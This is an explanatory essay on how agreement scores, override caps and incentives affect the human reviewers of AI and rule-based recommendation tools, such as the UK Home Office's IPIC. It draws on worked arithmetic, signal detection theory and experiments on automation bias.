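# Scoring human reviewers on agreement with the AI model they oversee

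## What agreement scores and override rates measure

Organizations that use AI or other automated systems to make recommendations about people often have a human reviewer accept or reject each recommendation. In British immigration enforcement, caseworkers review recommendations from a tool called IPIC (Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases). The tool applies rules to Home Office records to rank people by priority and suggest a next step for each, such as preparing their removal from the country. A caseworker looks at the case and chooses "accept" or "reject".

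Rejecting an IPIC recommendation takes more work than accepting one. Privacy International (2025), a campaign group that complained to the UK data protection regulator about the tool, reviewed the Home Office's training materials. A caseworker who rejects a recommendation has to enter an explanation and make sure the case does not come back into the tool for the same recommendation. Accepting a recommendation requires no explanation. Managers can run reports on all activity in the tool, over periods from a week to six months. Chiusi (2026), in *Automated Discrimination*, lists IPIC among the tools on trial or in use in the UK immigration system.

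A manager who finds that reviewers rejected 5% of the AI model's recommendations last month has learned very little about the quality of the review, mostly for arithmetic reasons.

A *reviewer* is a person with authority to accept or change a model's output before it takes effect, or to correct it afterwards. A *model* can be a set of fixed rules, like IPIC's, or a system that learns from data. An *override* is a reviewer's decision that differs from the model's recommendation, so each of the caseworker's rejections is an override. The *override rate* is the share of reviewed outputs that reviewers override. An *agreement score* is any performance measure that rises when a reviewer's decisions match the model's. The simplest is one minus the override rate, so a caseworker who rejects 5% of recommendations scores 95%. An *override cap* is a stated maximum share of outputs that reviewers may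 override.

A manager can calculate all of these without knowing whether the model was right. Two other rates require that knowledge. The *catch rate* is the share of the model's wrong outputs that reviewers override, and the *false override rate* is the share of its correct outputs that they override.

*Nominal oversight* is review that exists in procedure but would seldom change a wrong output, so its catch rate is close to zero whatever its override rate. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) similarly contrasts involvement that improves decisions with a "symbolic gesture". Gaube, Langer and colleagues, in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. They warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do it.

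### Targets, monitoring and effort

An employer can push reviewers toward the model's answer in more than one way, and an outsider would have to look in different places to find the pressure.

Some organisations put a number in writing, such as a 1% target in health coverage or a 15% cap on overrides in pretrial release. Staff then know the limit, and so does anyone who obtains the document. An outright ban on overrides is a cap of zero, and it need not appear in the official rules. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories, which decided how much support each person got. Advisers had formal authority to change the category, but according to the EDPS, local managers in some places, fearing scrutiny from higher up, discouraged or prohibited them from doing so.

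A target can also work as an agreement score without mentioning the model. Australia's Robodebt scheme compared tax records with the income that welfare recipients had reported, and generated debt notices from the differences. Employees were formally responsible for checking the notices. The EDPS describes performance targets that put the number of notices issued ahead of their accuracy. That number goes up only when an employee lets a notice through, so it rises with agreement even if the agency didn't intend it to.

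Other employers monitor overrides without stating a limit, so each reviewer has to guess how many would look bad. Meetings about overrides in child protection are one example, and the activity reports from IPIC, the Home Office's tool, at least make such monitoring possible. *Decision notice* (2024), a ruling by Britain's information regulator, the ICO, on a request for documents about the tool, quotes the Home Office as saying "There are no targets on levels of accept and rejects." The department added that it encourages staff to reject a recommendation when the action is not appropriate. The regulator accepted this description, but the case was about which documents the Home Office had to release, and the regulator did not examine how caseworkers behave or what managers do with the reports.

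Procedure can also favour agreement, even with no target or manager involved. IPIC's explanation box makes rejecting slower than accepting, though the Home Office says that staff must still enter an accepted action in the main casework system before it happens, which narrows the difference. Explanations tell whoever maintains the rules what went wrong, but the problem is requiring them only for rejections. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) proposes a documented reason for agreement as well as for disagreement, and an audit of a sample of agreements to look for rubber-stamping. That would reduce the imbalance, but where reviewers accept 95% of outputs, they would have to write twenty times as many explanations, and those in a hurry would probably start pasting in stock phrases.

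These arrangements can overlap. IPIC has both reports and unequal effort, but the Home Office says it has no target. An inspector who asked only about targets would get a truthful "no" and would not learn about the reports or the unequal effort.

### Automation bias and rewarded conformity

Reviewers also show *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even when nobody rewards them for accepting it. The review article *Augmentation or erosion?* takes its clearest estimate from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build up trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced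 readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. These are very large drops among people who could do the task, but their size may not carry over to a working clinic because the system was simulated and the experimenters chose its error rate.

Training does not seem to remove the problem. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarizes a randomized trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. They worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70% did. Physicians whose version contained deliberate, clinically significant errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those who saw error-free suggestions.

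Conformity that somebody rewards is different, because the reviewer may know the output is wrong and accept it anyway to avoid the consequences of overriding it. The EDPS describes operators who hold back because they fear repercussions, particularly if the system later turns out to have been right. The reward can also be unofficial. The same publication reports experiments with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending, who did not tend to follow a fair AI system's recommendations more than an unfair one's. The employees among them tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness, whether or not anyone had spelled those interests out.

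An override log shows a wrong output as accepted whether the reviewer believed it or spotted the error and accepted it anyway. Even a more careful record may not separate the two cases. In *Under what influence*, Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues ask people for a judgment before and after they see the AI's advice. When someone starts out right, sees wrong advice and ends up wrong, they count it toward automation bias. That is reasonable in an experiment where participants have no incentive to agree. In a workplace with an agreement score, the same sequence could come from a reviewer who never changed their mind but didn't want an override on their record. The difference matters because a better interface might reduce automation bias but wouldn't help a reviewer who has already spotted the error.

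### The arithmetic of an override rate

Let *e* be the model's error rate, *h* the catch rate and *f* the false override rate. Reviewers can override a wrong output or a correct one. Wrong outputs make up a share *e* of the total, and reviewers override a fraction *h* of them. Correct outputs make up the remaining 1 − *e*, and reviewers override a fraction *f* of those. So the override rate *r* is:

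r = e·h + (1 − e)·f

The manager's log contains *r* and none of the three quantities on the right.

For example, two teams might review the same model, which is wrong 10% of the time, and each override 5% of its outputs. Each case has only two possible answers, so overriding a wrong output always corrects it. Team A has a catch rate of 41% and a false override rate of 1%. In 1,000 cases, it corrects 41 of the 100 wrong outputs and spoils 9 of the 900 correct ones, for a total of 50 overrides. The final decisions are wrong in 68 cases (6.8%), made up of the 59 errors it missed and the 9 it introduced.

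Team B has a catch rate of 5% and a false override rate of 5%. It corrects 5 wrong outputs and spoils 45 correct ones, which makes 50 overrides, the same number as Team A. It leaves 95 errors in place and adds 45, so its review raises the share of wrong decisions from 10% with the model alone to 14%.

A flawless reviewer overrides every wrong output and no correct one. With this model, that means overriding 10% of cases and scoring 90% on agreement, which is lower than the 100% scored by someone who accepts every output without reading it.

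| Reviewer of a model that is wrong 10% of the time | Catch rate | False override rate | Override rate | Agreement score | Final decisions wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawless | 100% | 0% | 10% | 90% | 0% |
| Team A | 41% | 1% | 5% | 95% | 6.8% |
| Accepts everything | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 10% |
| Team B | 5% | 5% | 5% | 95% | 14% |
| Very suspicious | 90% | 20% | 27% | 73% | 19% |

The rows are ordered from the best final decisions to the worst, but the agreement scores follow no order. As the model gets worse, the flawless reviewer's score also falls further below that of the reviewer who reads nothing. If the model were wrong 30% of the time, the flawless reviewer would score 70% and the other would still score 100%.

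Team B's results in the table are an argument for agreement scores. If Team B accepted everything, its share of wrong decisions would fall from 14% to 10%, so an employer with a team like that should tell it to agree more. Accepting everything would raise Team A's share from 6.8% to 10%. The employer therefore has to know which kind of team it has, and it can't learn that from the override rate.

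How much does the override rate leave open? The share of wrong final decisions, *w*, is the errors that reviewers miss plus the correct outputs that they spoil:

w = e·(1 − h) + (1 − e)·f = e + r − 2·e·h

If the model's error rate is 10% and the override rate is 5%, *w* can range from 5%, when every override is right, to 15%, when every override is wrong. Review produces fewer errors than the model alone only if more than half of the overrides are right. That share is 82% for Team A and 10% for Team B.

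An override rate is still useful to someone who also knows the model's error rate. If reviewers never override a model that is sometimes wrong, their catch rate is zero. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), on software that AI models build and test, makes this one of its checks: an operator who never overrides a machine with a known rate of error "is not reviewing", whatever the process document says. When the override rate is below the error rate, some errors must be getting through, and the share of final decisions that are wrong is at least the difference between the two rates. For example, a 5% cap on overrides of a model that is wrong 10% of the time guarantees that at least 5% of final decisions are wrong, even if reviewers make no mistakes before reaching the cap. When the override rate is above the error rate, reviewers must be overriding some correct outputs.

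An override rate that matches the model's error rate does not prove that the review was good, though. A reviewer who overrode a random 10% of cases would match this model's error rate exactly, and 18% of the final decisions would be wrong. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) lists rejection and correction rates among the things to check when verifying human supervision, but notes that a high correction rate does not necessarily mean desirable oversight. It also calls for reviews of individual cases.

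### Skill and suspicion

Signal detection theory is psychologists' standard way to distinguish these cases. It separates how well a person can tell two kinds of thing apart, such as a faint tone and background noise, from how ready the person is to say "yes, I heard it". Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply the theory to people who look for inaccurate and unfair outputs. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies it to tests in which job candidates check AI-assisted work. Its "hit rate" is the share of errors that the candidate corrects, and its "false-alarm rate" is the share of true statements that the candidate changes. These correspond to a reviewer's catch rate and false override rate.

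The calculation converts each rate into a position on a normal curve. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between the two positions:

d′ = Φ⁻¹(h) − Φ⁻¹(f)

Φ⁻¹ is the function that turns a proportion into a position on the curve. A *d′* of zero means the reviewer's overrides are unrelated to whether the model is wrong. The criterion is the average of the two positions with its sign reversed. It is high for a reviewer who needs strong evidence before overriding.

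Team B has a *d′* of zero, so its overrides are no better than random. Team A and the very suspicious reviewer both have a *d′* of 2.1, which means they tell right outputs from wrong ones about equally well. The suspicious reviewer differs only in intervening more readily, with a criterion of −0.2 against Team A's 1.3. As a result, this reviewer has a catch rate of 90% but makes nearly three times as many wrong final decisions as Team A.

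If an employer rewarded reviewers for catching errors instead of for agreement, the suspicious reviewer would score well above Team A. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* says that a test that scores only caught errors "rewards suspicion". It proposes putting true but surprising statements next to the errors and counting false alarms too.

Whether the suspicious reviewer does worse than Team A depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. In 1,000 cases, the suspicious reviewer misses 10 errors and overrides 180 correct outputs, while Team A misses 59 errors and overrides 9 correct outputs. The suspicious reviewer therefore misses 49 fewer errors but makes 171 more false overrides, and is the better reviewer if a missed error does more than about three and a half times the damage of a false override. An agreement score doesn't reflect this difference in harm because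 it counts every override the same.

### Agreement in four medical experiments

The two teams are hypothetical, but similar cases appear in real data. Campagner and colleagues combined four medical experiments, with more than 300 clinicians and about 15,000 decisions. In each experiment, participants gave a diagnosis, saw an AI system's advice and then gave a final diagnosis.

That design makes eight patterns possible, since the doctor's first judgment, the AI's advice and the doctor's final decision can each be right or wrong. An agreement score counts four of them the same way: the doctor and the AI were both right from the start, the doctor was wrong and took good advice, the doctor was right and gave way to bad advice, or both were wrong from the start. In the first and last cases the AI had no effect on the answer, which is why the researchers object to treating agreement as a measure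 of how much people rely on a system.

In the heart-tracing experiment, 21 medical professionals in Siena read 20 electrocardiograms with a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time. Their final answers matched the AI's in 79% of cases. In the endoscopy experiment, 274 specialists and trainees judged short video clips with a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time, and they matched it in 81% of cases. The two groups would get similar agreement scores, but 27% of the agreements on heart tracings were wrong, compared with 11% in endoscopy.

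The identity gives a rough breakdown of those figures if we accept the AI's stated accuracy and treat each case as having one right and one wrong answer. The heart-tracing group caught about 29% of the AI's errors and overrode about 18% of its correct answers. The endoscopy group caught about 55% and overrode about 10%. By these estimates, roughly a third of the final answers on heart tracings were wrong, slightly more than if everyone had copied the AI. On endoscopy, about 17% were wrong, slightly fewer than if everyone had copied it. The groups were different doctors doing different tasks, so the comparison doesn't show which was more careful. The AI's advice also plainly helped the heart-tracing group, since only 56% of its first judgments were correct. An administrator couldn't learn from the two agreement rates alone how many of the AI's errors each group caught, how many correct answers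 it overrode, or whether the advice helped.

### Why the error rate and the catch rate are often unknown

The researchers could calculate these figures because they had chosen cases with known answers. Most employers know only what the model recommended and what the reviewer decided, and have to find out some other way which was right.

Deciding whether the reviewers or the model were right requires information from outside the decision log. If Team B's manager assumes that every override corrected a model error and that the model was right in all other cases, the team appears to have caught all 50 errors in 1,000 cases. If the manager instead assumes that the model is always right, the same 50 overrides all appear to be mistakes. Agreement scores are based on this second assumption.

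Waiting to see how cases turn out can sometimes show whether a reviewer was right, but in many of the decisions where reviewers matter most, the outcome is visible only for the option that somebody chose. This is the *selective labels* problem. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) gives two simple examples: a bank learns whether an applicant would repay only if it makes the loan, and an employer learns how a candidate performs only if it hires them. In the bail example in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), a court never finds out whether a person it detained would have come back for trial or committed another offence.

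An invented example shows how much an override rate leaves out. A model makes 1,000 pretrial recommendations, 800 for release and 200 for detention. Judges detain 30 of the 800 and release 20 of the 200, so their override rate is 5%. A release recommendation counts as wrong if the person would miss court, and a detention recommendation counts as wrong if the person would turn up when released. Of the 770 people released on the model's recommendation, 70 miss court, so the judges failed to catch 70 of the model's errors. Of the 20 people released against its recommendation, 15 turn up, so the judges caught 15 errors.

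Nobody can observe whether the other 210 people would have missed court if released, because they were all detained. Anywhere from none to all of the 30 whom judges detained against the model's advice might have missed court, and the same is true of the 180 whom both wanted to detain. The override rate is 5% in every case, but depending on how many in each group would have missed court, the model's error rate could be anywhere from 8.5% to 29.5%, and the judges' catch rate anywhere from about 6% to 39%.

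The hidden cases also bias the record in favor of agreement. If a judge releases someone against the model's advice and that person disappears, everyone can see both the mistake and the model's warning. A mistaken detention that the model recommended never becomes visible as a mistake, so a review of outcomes for bad decisions would find some of the overrides and none of the accepted detentions.

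Statisticians can narrow the range by looking at similar people who were released. This works only if detained and released people with the same recorded details are really alike, and if every kind of case has some chance of ending in release. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives methods that reach a single estimate under conditions like these. It also covers the case of a judge who acts on information the algorithm never had, where the best available result, for particular ways of counting errors, is a range. This is a problem for measuring human review, because a common reason to have a reviewer is that the person may know something the model does not. The more often that is true, the less the comparison with similar people can be trusted.

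Observed outcomes may also be the wrong ones to check decisions against. Re-arrest is a stand-in for a new offence, but some offences never lead to an arrest. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) finds both missing outcomes and imperfect stand-ins in child welfare, where a model may predict placement in foster care. That outcome is recorded only for children whose cases an agency chose to investigate. Placement is also an official's decision, so a model can predict it well and still be a poor guide to whether a child was in danger. And a decision can change the outcome used to check it. If an investigation leads to help for the family and no harm follows, the original warning may look like a false alarm.

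It is hard to say what outcome would show that a caseworker using the IPIC list had decided correctly, because whether an immigration action was appropriate is a judgment that no later event settles. According to the ICO's account of the case, the Home Office checks its rules and data every year on a random sample. It could find a faulty rule this way, but it could calculate an error rate only if experienced staff decided the sampled cases afresh, without seeing what the tool had recommended. To calculate a catch rate, it would also have to compare those fresh decisions with the caseworkers' own, or else put *seeded errors* (cases with a known wrong output) into the queue beforehand.

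## How the score changes a reviewer's decisions

If every override brings a penalty, such as a smaller bonus, a worse rating or an awkward meeting, a reviewer who suspects that the model is wrong needs to be surer before overriding it than the case alone would require. How much surer depends on the size of the penalty and on how often anyone finds out whether the decision was right.

### The override threshold

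Suppose that each case has two possible answers, so if the model is wrong, the other answer is right. The reviewer thinks the model is wrong with probability *p*. A correct decision adds *v* to the reviewer's payoff, and each override subtracts *c*, whether or not it was justified. Suppose also that the reviewer is risk-neutral, meaning they care only about their average payoff.

Accepting the output is correct with probability 1 − *p*, so it is worth (1 − *p*)·*v* on average. Overriding is correct with probability *p* and always costs *c*, so it is worth *p*·*v* − *c*. Overriding is the better choice only if:

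p > 1/2 + c/(2v)

If there is no penalty for overriding the model, the reviewer picks the likelier answer, so the threshold for overriding is 50% confidence that the model is wrong. If the penalty is a fifth of the value of a correct decision, the threshold rises to 60%. A reviewer who is 55% sure that the model is wrong will then accept its output.

This assumes that the employer always learns who was right. Suppose instead that errors come to light only with probability *d*, and that an undiscovered error costs the reviewer nothing. Being right is then worth only *d*·*v* more than being wrong, but the override still appears in the log every time. The threshold becomes:

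p > 1/2 + c/(2dv)

If one error in ten comes to light (*d* = 0.1) and the penalty for an override (*c*) is a tenth of *v*, the threshold is 100%. Even a reviewer who is certain that the model is wrong gains nothing by overriding it, because the penalty for overriding equals the average penalty for letting the error through. A reviewer never gains by overriding when *c* is at least *d*·*v*.

The table shows this effect for a model that is wrong 10% of the time. The reviewers tell right outputs from wrong ones as well as Team A in the earlier example, and they follow the threshold exactly. In every row except the first, the penalty for an override is a tenth of *v*.

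| Errors that come to light | Confidence needed to override | Catch rate | Override rate | Final decisions wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any share, with no charge for overriding | 50% | 50% | 6.6% | 6.6% |
| All | 55% | 46% | 5.9% | 6.6% |
| 1 in 2 | 60% | 42% | 5.2% | 6.7% |
| 1 in 5 | 75% | 30% | 3.4% | 7.4% |
| 1 in 8 | 90% | 15% | 1.6% | 8.6% |
| 1 in 10 | Overriding never pays | 0% | 0% | 10% |

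The penalty for overriding the model does almost no harm when every error is discovered, because the overrides it prevents were about as likely to be wrong as right. When only one error in ten is discovered, the same penalty makes review worthless. An employer that rarely checks outcomes therefore has reason to worry about even a mild agreement score. For reviewers like Team B, whose overrides were no better than random, a penalty improves decisions.

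Some of the assumptions make the threshold look too high and others too low. Many reviewers care about the person whose case they are deciding, whether or not anyone will find out if they were right. If that makes a correct decision worth an extra tenth of *v* to them, the threshold in the worst row falls from 100% to 75%. But if there are more than two possible answers, a reviewer can correctly reject the model's answer and still choose another wrong one, which makes overriding less attractive.

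The two kinds of error may also be discovered at different rates, as in the bail example, where a mistaken release was visible but a mistaken detention was not. If wrong overrides are discovered half the time and wrong acceptances one time in ten, a reviewer needs to be 83% sure the model is wrong before overriding it, even with no penalty for disagreeing.

*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models a gentler penalty, in which a judge or doctor suffers an extra loss only if they override the algorithm and turn out to be wrong. The paper gives fear of audits and of a backlash as reasons for this loss. If the extra loss is as large as the ordinary loss from a mistake, the reviewer has to be 67% sure that the algorithm is wrong before overriding it, up from 50%. This threshold never reaches 100%, however large the extra loss gets,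 because someone who is certain of being right doesn't expect to incur it. The threshold also doesn't depend on how often errors come to light, provided that wrong overrides and wrong agreements come to light equally often. An employer that wants fewer bad overrides would therefore do less damage by penalising only the overrides that prove wrong than by counting every override against the reviewer.

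McLaughlin and Spiess propose changing the algorithm instead, so that it makes no recommendation when it is least certain. The reviewer then has no recommendation to go against in the cases where their own knowledge is most useful.

### What a cap does to the catch rate

An override cap costs a reviewer nothing until they get close to it, and then it stops them completely. With a model error rate of *e* and a catch rate of *h*, the wrong outputs that reviewers override make up *e*·*h* of all cases. If the cap is *k*, that share can't be larger than *k*, so:

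h ≤ k/e

If reviewers can disagree with a model in at most 15% of cases and the model is wrong in 25%, they can catch at most 60% of its errors. Even flawless reviewers would leave 10% of final decisions wrong. This limit also follows from the accounting in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025).

Real reviewers won't reach that limit, because their mistaken overrides also count toward the cap. If they override 4% of the model's correct outputs, those overrides use 3 of the 15 percentage points, and the highest possible catch rate falls to 48%.

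A 15% cap leaves enough room for reviewers to catch every error when the model is wrong 5% of the time, but it can become too low if the error rate rises, for example when an agency applies the model to people unlike those in its training data. At an error rate of 40%, the same cap would limit the catch rate to 37.5%. Reviewers with unusually difficult cases would have the same problem if the cap applied to each person separately.

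A reviewer who has nearly reached the monthly cap in the third week also has a reason to save the remaining overrides for obvious errors, so the cap raises the threshold for overriding the model even before the reviewer runs out.

Baseball has a limit that avoids part of this problem. In 2026 Major League Baseball let players challenge an umpire's ball or strike call, with an automated system giving the final ruling. Each team starts with two challenges and loses one only when it fails, whereas an override cap counts justified and unjustified overrides alike. Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic*, counted 8,447 challenges in 1,974 games, and 53.6% of the challenges succeeded. Players still didn't challenge many calls that the system would have overturned. They were contesting a person's decision rather than a model's, but the same rule could apply to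 either. Baseball can use this rule because a camera system settles each challenge at once, which few offices could match.

### Why effort falls

The effects described so far arise after the reviewer has formed an opinion about the case. The score also affects whether forming one is worth the reviewer's time.

Imagine that reading the file always reveals whether the model is right. A reviewer who accepts without reading is wrong in a share *e* of cases and pays for it when the error comes to light. Reading lets them avoid those losses, but they pay the charge for each override. The average gain from reading one file is:

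e·(d·v − c)

If a model is wrong 10% of the time and the override charge is a tenth of *v*, the reviewer's gain from reading the file is 9% of *v* when every error is discovered. When one error in five is discovered, the gain is 1% of *v*, and a reviewer will skip the file if the effort of reading it outweighs that gain. When one in ten is discovered, the gain is zero. If the employer rewards only agreement, reading the file can't raise the reviewer's score, but it can lower it by giving them a reason to override the model.

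Effort can fall without an agreement score as well. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, model a person who earns a reward for a correct answer, pays a penalty for a wrong one and bears a cost for working the problem out. That person accepts the AI's answer whenever:

AI's chance of being right ≥ own chance − effort cost/(reward + penalty)

Suppose a reviewer who checks an answer would be right 90% of the time, and the effort of checking weighs a fifth as much with them as the reward and penalty combined. That reviewer will accept an answer that is only 75% likely to be right without checking it. The decision doesn't come from confusion about the AI, so better training or a clearer explanation of its output wouldn't change it unless checking became quicker.

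The more accurate the model, the less reason a reviewer has to read the file. Suppose the reviewer values the effort of reading a file at £1, every error is discovered, and there is no penalty for overriding the model. Reading is then worthwhile only if a correct decision is worth at least £10 to the reviewer when the model is wrong 10% of the time, £100 when it is wrong 1% of the time, and £1,000 when it is wrong 0.1% of the time. If only one error in ten is discovered, these figures are ten times higher.

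*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves a general version of this result. If pay depends only on observed accuracy, the cost of getting any effort from the human grows without limit as the AI approaches perfection. The paper builds on work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative summarises that work for managers in *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, noting that AI tools tend to fail rarely and unpredictably, and that the failures can be expensive. An employer that adds an agreement score to such a tool penalises overrides when it already has trouble paying people enough to look for errors.

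Reviewers who stop checking also stop learning about the model. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an analysis by de Véricourt and Gurkan in which people who supervise a machine may never find out whether it is better than they are, partly because they don't explore enough. An agreement score discourages exploration because a reviewer who tries overruling the model on a doubtful case loses points. After a year of accepting everything, a reviewer may sincerely believe the model is nearly always right but have very little evidence for it.

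### Yes men

The economist Canice Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, explained how a sensible reward for effort can lead employees to tell their superiors what those superiors already believe. Overcoming Bias' *Why Yes Men* describes a boss who needs an estimate of some number, such as the best value for part of a design. A worker can investigate, and the harder they work, the more accurate their estimate will be. The boss also has a rougher estimate. If nobody will ever have better information about the number than these two estimates, the boss can reward the worker only for getting close to the boss's own.

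Scoring a worker on agreement with the boss works well at first. Suppose the boss privately thinks the number is 100 and the worker doesn't know this. Both are trying to estimate the same thing, so the worker's best guess at the boss's figure is whatever the worker's own investigation finds. Careful work brings the two figures closer on average. The worker therefore has a reason to make an effort and to report the result honestly.

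Suppose the worker finds 140 but has gathered from a remark in a meeting that the boss thinks the figure is about 100. A report of 140 would look like careless work, so the worker reports 120, which pays better. The boss then receives a mixture of the worker's evidence and the boss's own opinion, and can't separate the two without knowing how much the worker had heard about that opinion.

In Prendergast's model, workers conform because the firm needs to make them exert effort, even if the boss doesn't enjoy flattery. This conformity reduces efficiency even when workers are risk-neutral, and it tends to make decisions more centralised. Prendergast shows that a firm may do better to drop incentive pay so that workers remain honest.

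An agreement score rewards reviewers for staying close to the model's opinion, much as a firm may reward subordinates for staying close to their superior's. In both cases the organisation loses what only the subordinate or reviewer knew. Organisations are most tempted to use such a score where nobody will ever learn the right answer. An employer that drops the score stops punishing honest disagreement but, like the firm, still gives people no reason to do the work of reading the file.

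Prendergast's worker has to guess what the boss thinks, while a reviewer can usually see the AI model's recommendation on the screen. The worker's pay encourages effort only because investigating the problem helps predict the boss's opinion. A reviewer who can see the recommendation can match it without investigating anything. So when the recommendation is visible, an agreement score produces the conformity in Prendergast's model without the effort that made it worth risking.

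An employer could restore some of the reviewer's effort by hiding the model's recommendation until the reviewer has decided, because reading the case would then be a good way to match the model. But a reviewer who had learned the patterns in the model's decisions would still have a reason to copy its mistakes. If they knew it flagged everyone with a gap in their address history, they would score higher by flagging those people too.

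A human boss can also change their mind. A boss who thinks the answer is 100 may reconsider when a reliable colleague explains why it is 140, but a fixed model's recommendation stays the same whatever the reviewer writes in the explanation box. When many reviewers work with one model, they all conform to the same errors, while employees with different bosses would be pushed in different directions.

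The most useful difference for an employer is that it often has a better standard for judging work than Prendergast's boss does, such as fresh decisions by experienced staff who haven't seen the model's output. An employer that has such a standard but uses the agreement score because it is cheaper can't claim it had no alternative.

One experiment suggests that people put less care into work that only a machine will judge. In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) paid 208 online workers to write captions for 20 images, with a $1 bonus for each caption ranked in the top 30%. They told a random half that ChatGPT would grade the captions and the others that a person would. Workers with the AI grader wrote longer captions (251 characters on average against 229) in less time (85 seconds against 94), and were about twice as likely to use outside tools. For a given length,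 their captions were worse, whether people or an AI scored them. The workers couldn't see a preferred answer to copy, so the experiment doesn't test conformity.

### Agreement and accountability without a score

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned reviewers to work with or without a score that rewards agreement with a model's recommendations. Existing experiments varied other factors, such as the advice, the pay for accuracy or who could see the reviewer's choices. A direct test would need cases with known answers and a private record of what participants believed, to distinguish automation bias from agreeing only for the reward.

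Automation bias can be strong even when people know that the machine can make mistakes. *Automation*, a report by Skitka for NASA, describes 80 students who performed simulated flying tasks, half of them with an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The researchers told this half that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and other instruments were always right. The aid made six recommendations that the instruments contradicted. Students with the aid followed an average of 3.92 of these, and 23% followed all six.

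*The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger and more recent example, in which 228 evaluators screened 48 entries in a global health competition run by MIT Solve. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, 72 were experts and 156 were community volunteers or other non-experts. Some worked alone, some saw an AI recommendation with no explanation, and some saw one with a written rationale. Across 3,002 decisions, evaluators with AI were 19% more likely to reach the AI's answer, and the effect was strongest when the AI recommended rejection. Evaluators agreed more often when the rationales were persuasive and consistent. Both groups with AI also screened better than the group without it, so much of the extra agreement may have been justified.

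Whether holding people responsible makes them check more seems to depend on what they are responsible for. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reported a series of experiments in which people who felt accountable for their accuracy or overall performance showed less automation bias. In a fuller experiment published in 2000, also with simulated flying tasks, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that making participants accountable for either one made them less likely to miss events that the automation had failed to report, or to follow its instructions against better evidence.

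The effect was less clear among professional pilots. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots fly simulated scenarios in modern cockpits and made some of them accountable for their performance, which had no significant effect. The researchers found afterwards that pilots who said they already felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors. But conscientious pilots may both feel more responsible and check more, in which case telling a careless pilot that they are accountable would achieve little.

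An agreement score makes a reviewer accountable for agreeing with the model rather than for being accurate. None of these studies tested that kind of accountability, so their encouraging results shouldn't be used to defend it. Lee and colleagues cite a review by Lerner and Tetlock, who found that accountability can reduce or amplify bias, depending on how people expect to have to justify themselves. A reviewer scored on agreement knows they won't have to justify agreeing with the model.

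### Paying for accuracy or independence

Paying people for correct answers has had surprisingly little effect. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind paper, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked online workers to fact-check sentences written by an AI model. They concentrated on sentences for which their AI fact-checker had low confidence. Some workers were offered a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they got at least 80% of their ratings right. Without AI help, average accuracy was 67.3% for workers offered no bonus and 68.9% for those offered one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

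The bonus did raise unassisted workers' accuracy on the sentences that the AI got wrong, from 61.4% to 67.1%. But workers who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still did significantly worse on those sentences than unassisted workers, even when both groups could earn the bonus. The bonus seems to have made people look harder at difficult sentences when they worked alone, but not to have protected them from the AI's wrong verdicts. The target may also have been too high to motivate many workers, since average accuracy was well below 80%.

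Holstein and colleagues tested the reverse of an agreement score. They showed 180 people distorted pictures, each with an AI's answer and confidence level, and gave them five minutes to classify up to 30. Participants could accept the AI's answer or solve the problem themselves. The researchers randomly assigned them to three pay schemes with the same maximum. The first group earned 6 pence for each correct answer. The second earned 3 pence for each correct answer, plus another 3 pence if they solved it themselves. The third earned 3 pence for each correct answer, plus a 6-pence bonus if they solved it themselves when the AI's confidence was low.

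| Pay scheme | Accepted the AI's answer without trying | Overall accuracy | Accuracy where people usually beat the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 50.5% | 64.3% | 49.9% |
| Bonus for solving any picture | 13.0% | 63.2% | 48.2% |
| Bonus only when AI confidence was low | 19.9% | 65.3% | 57.3% |

A bonus of a few pence changed how often people accepted the AI's answer by more than 30 percentage points, while overall accuracy barely moved. Much of the apparent independence was false, because when the bonus applied to every picture, participants often clicked "solve" and then entered the AI's answer anyway. They did this at a rate of 45.4%, compared with 17.3% in the group with no bonus. Some said they did it for the money.

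The experiment is good evidence that small rewards change recorded agreement, though it doesn't prove that a reward for agreement would have an equally strong effect in the other direction. It also gives employers reason to be cautious about fixing an agreement score by rewarding overrides or the appearance of effort. The bonus was useful only where the AI was likely to need help, and that depended on the AI's confidence reliably indicating its errors. People offered the bonus also found the task more demanding and completed fewer pictures.

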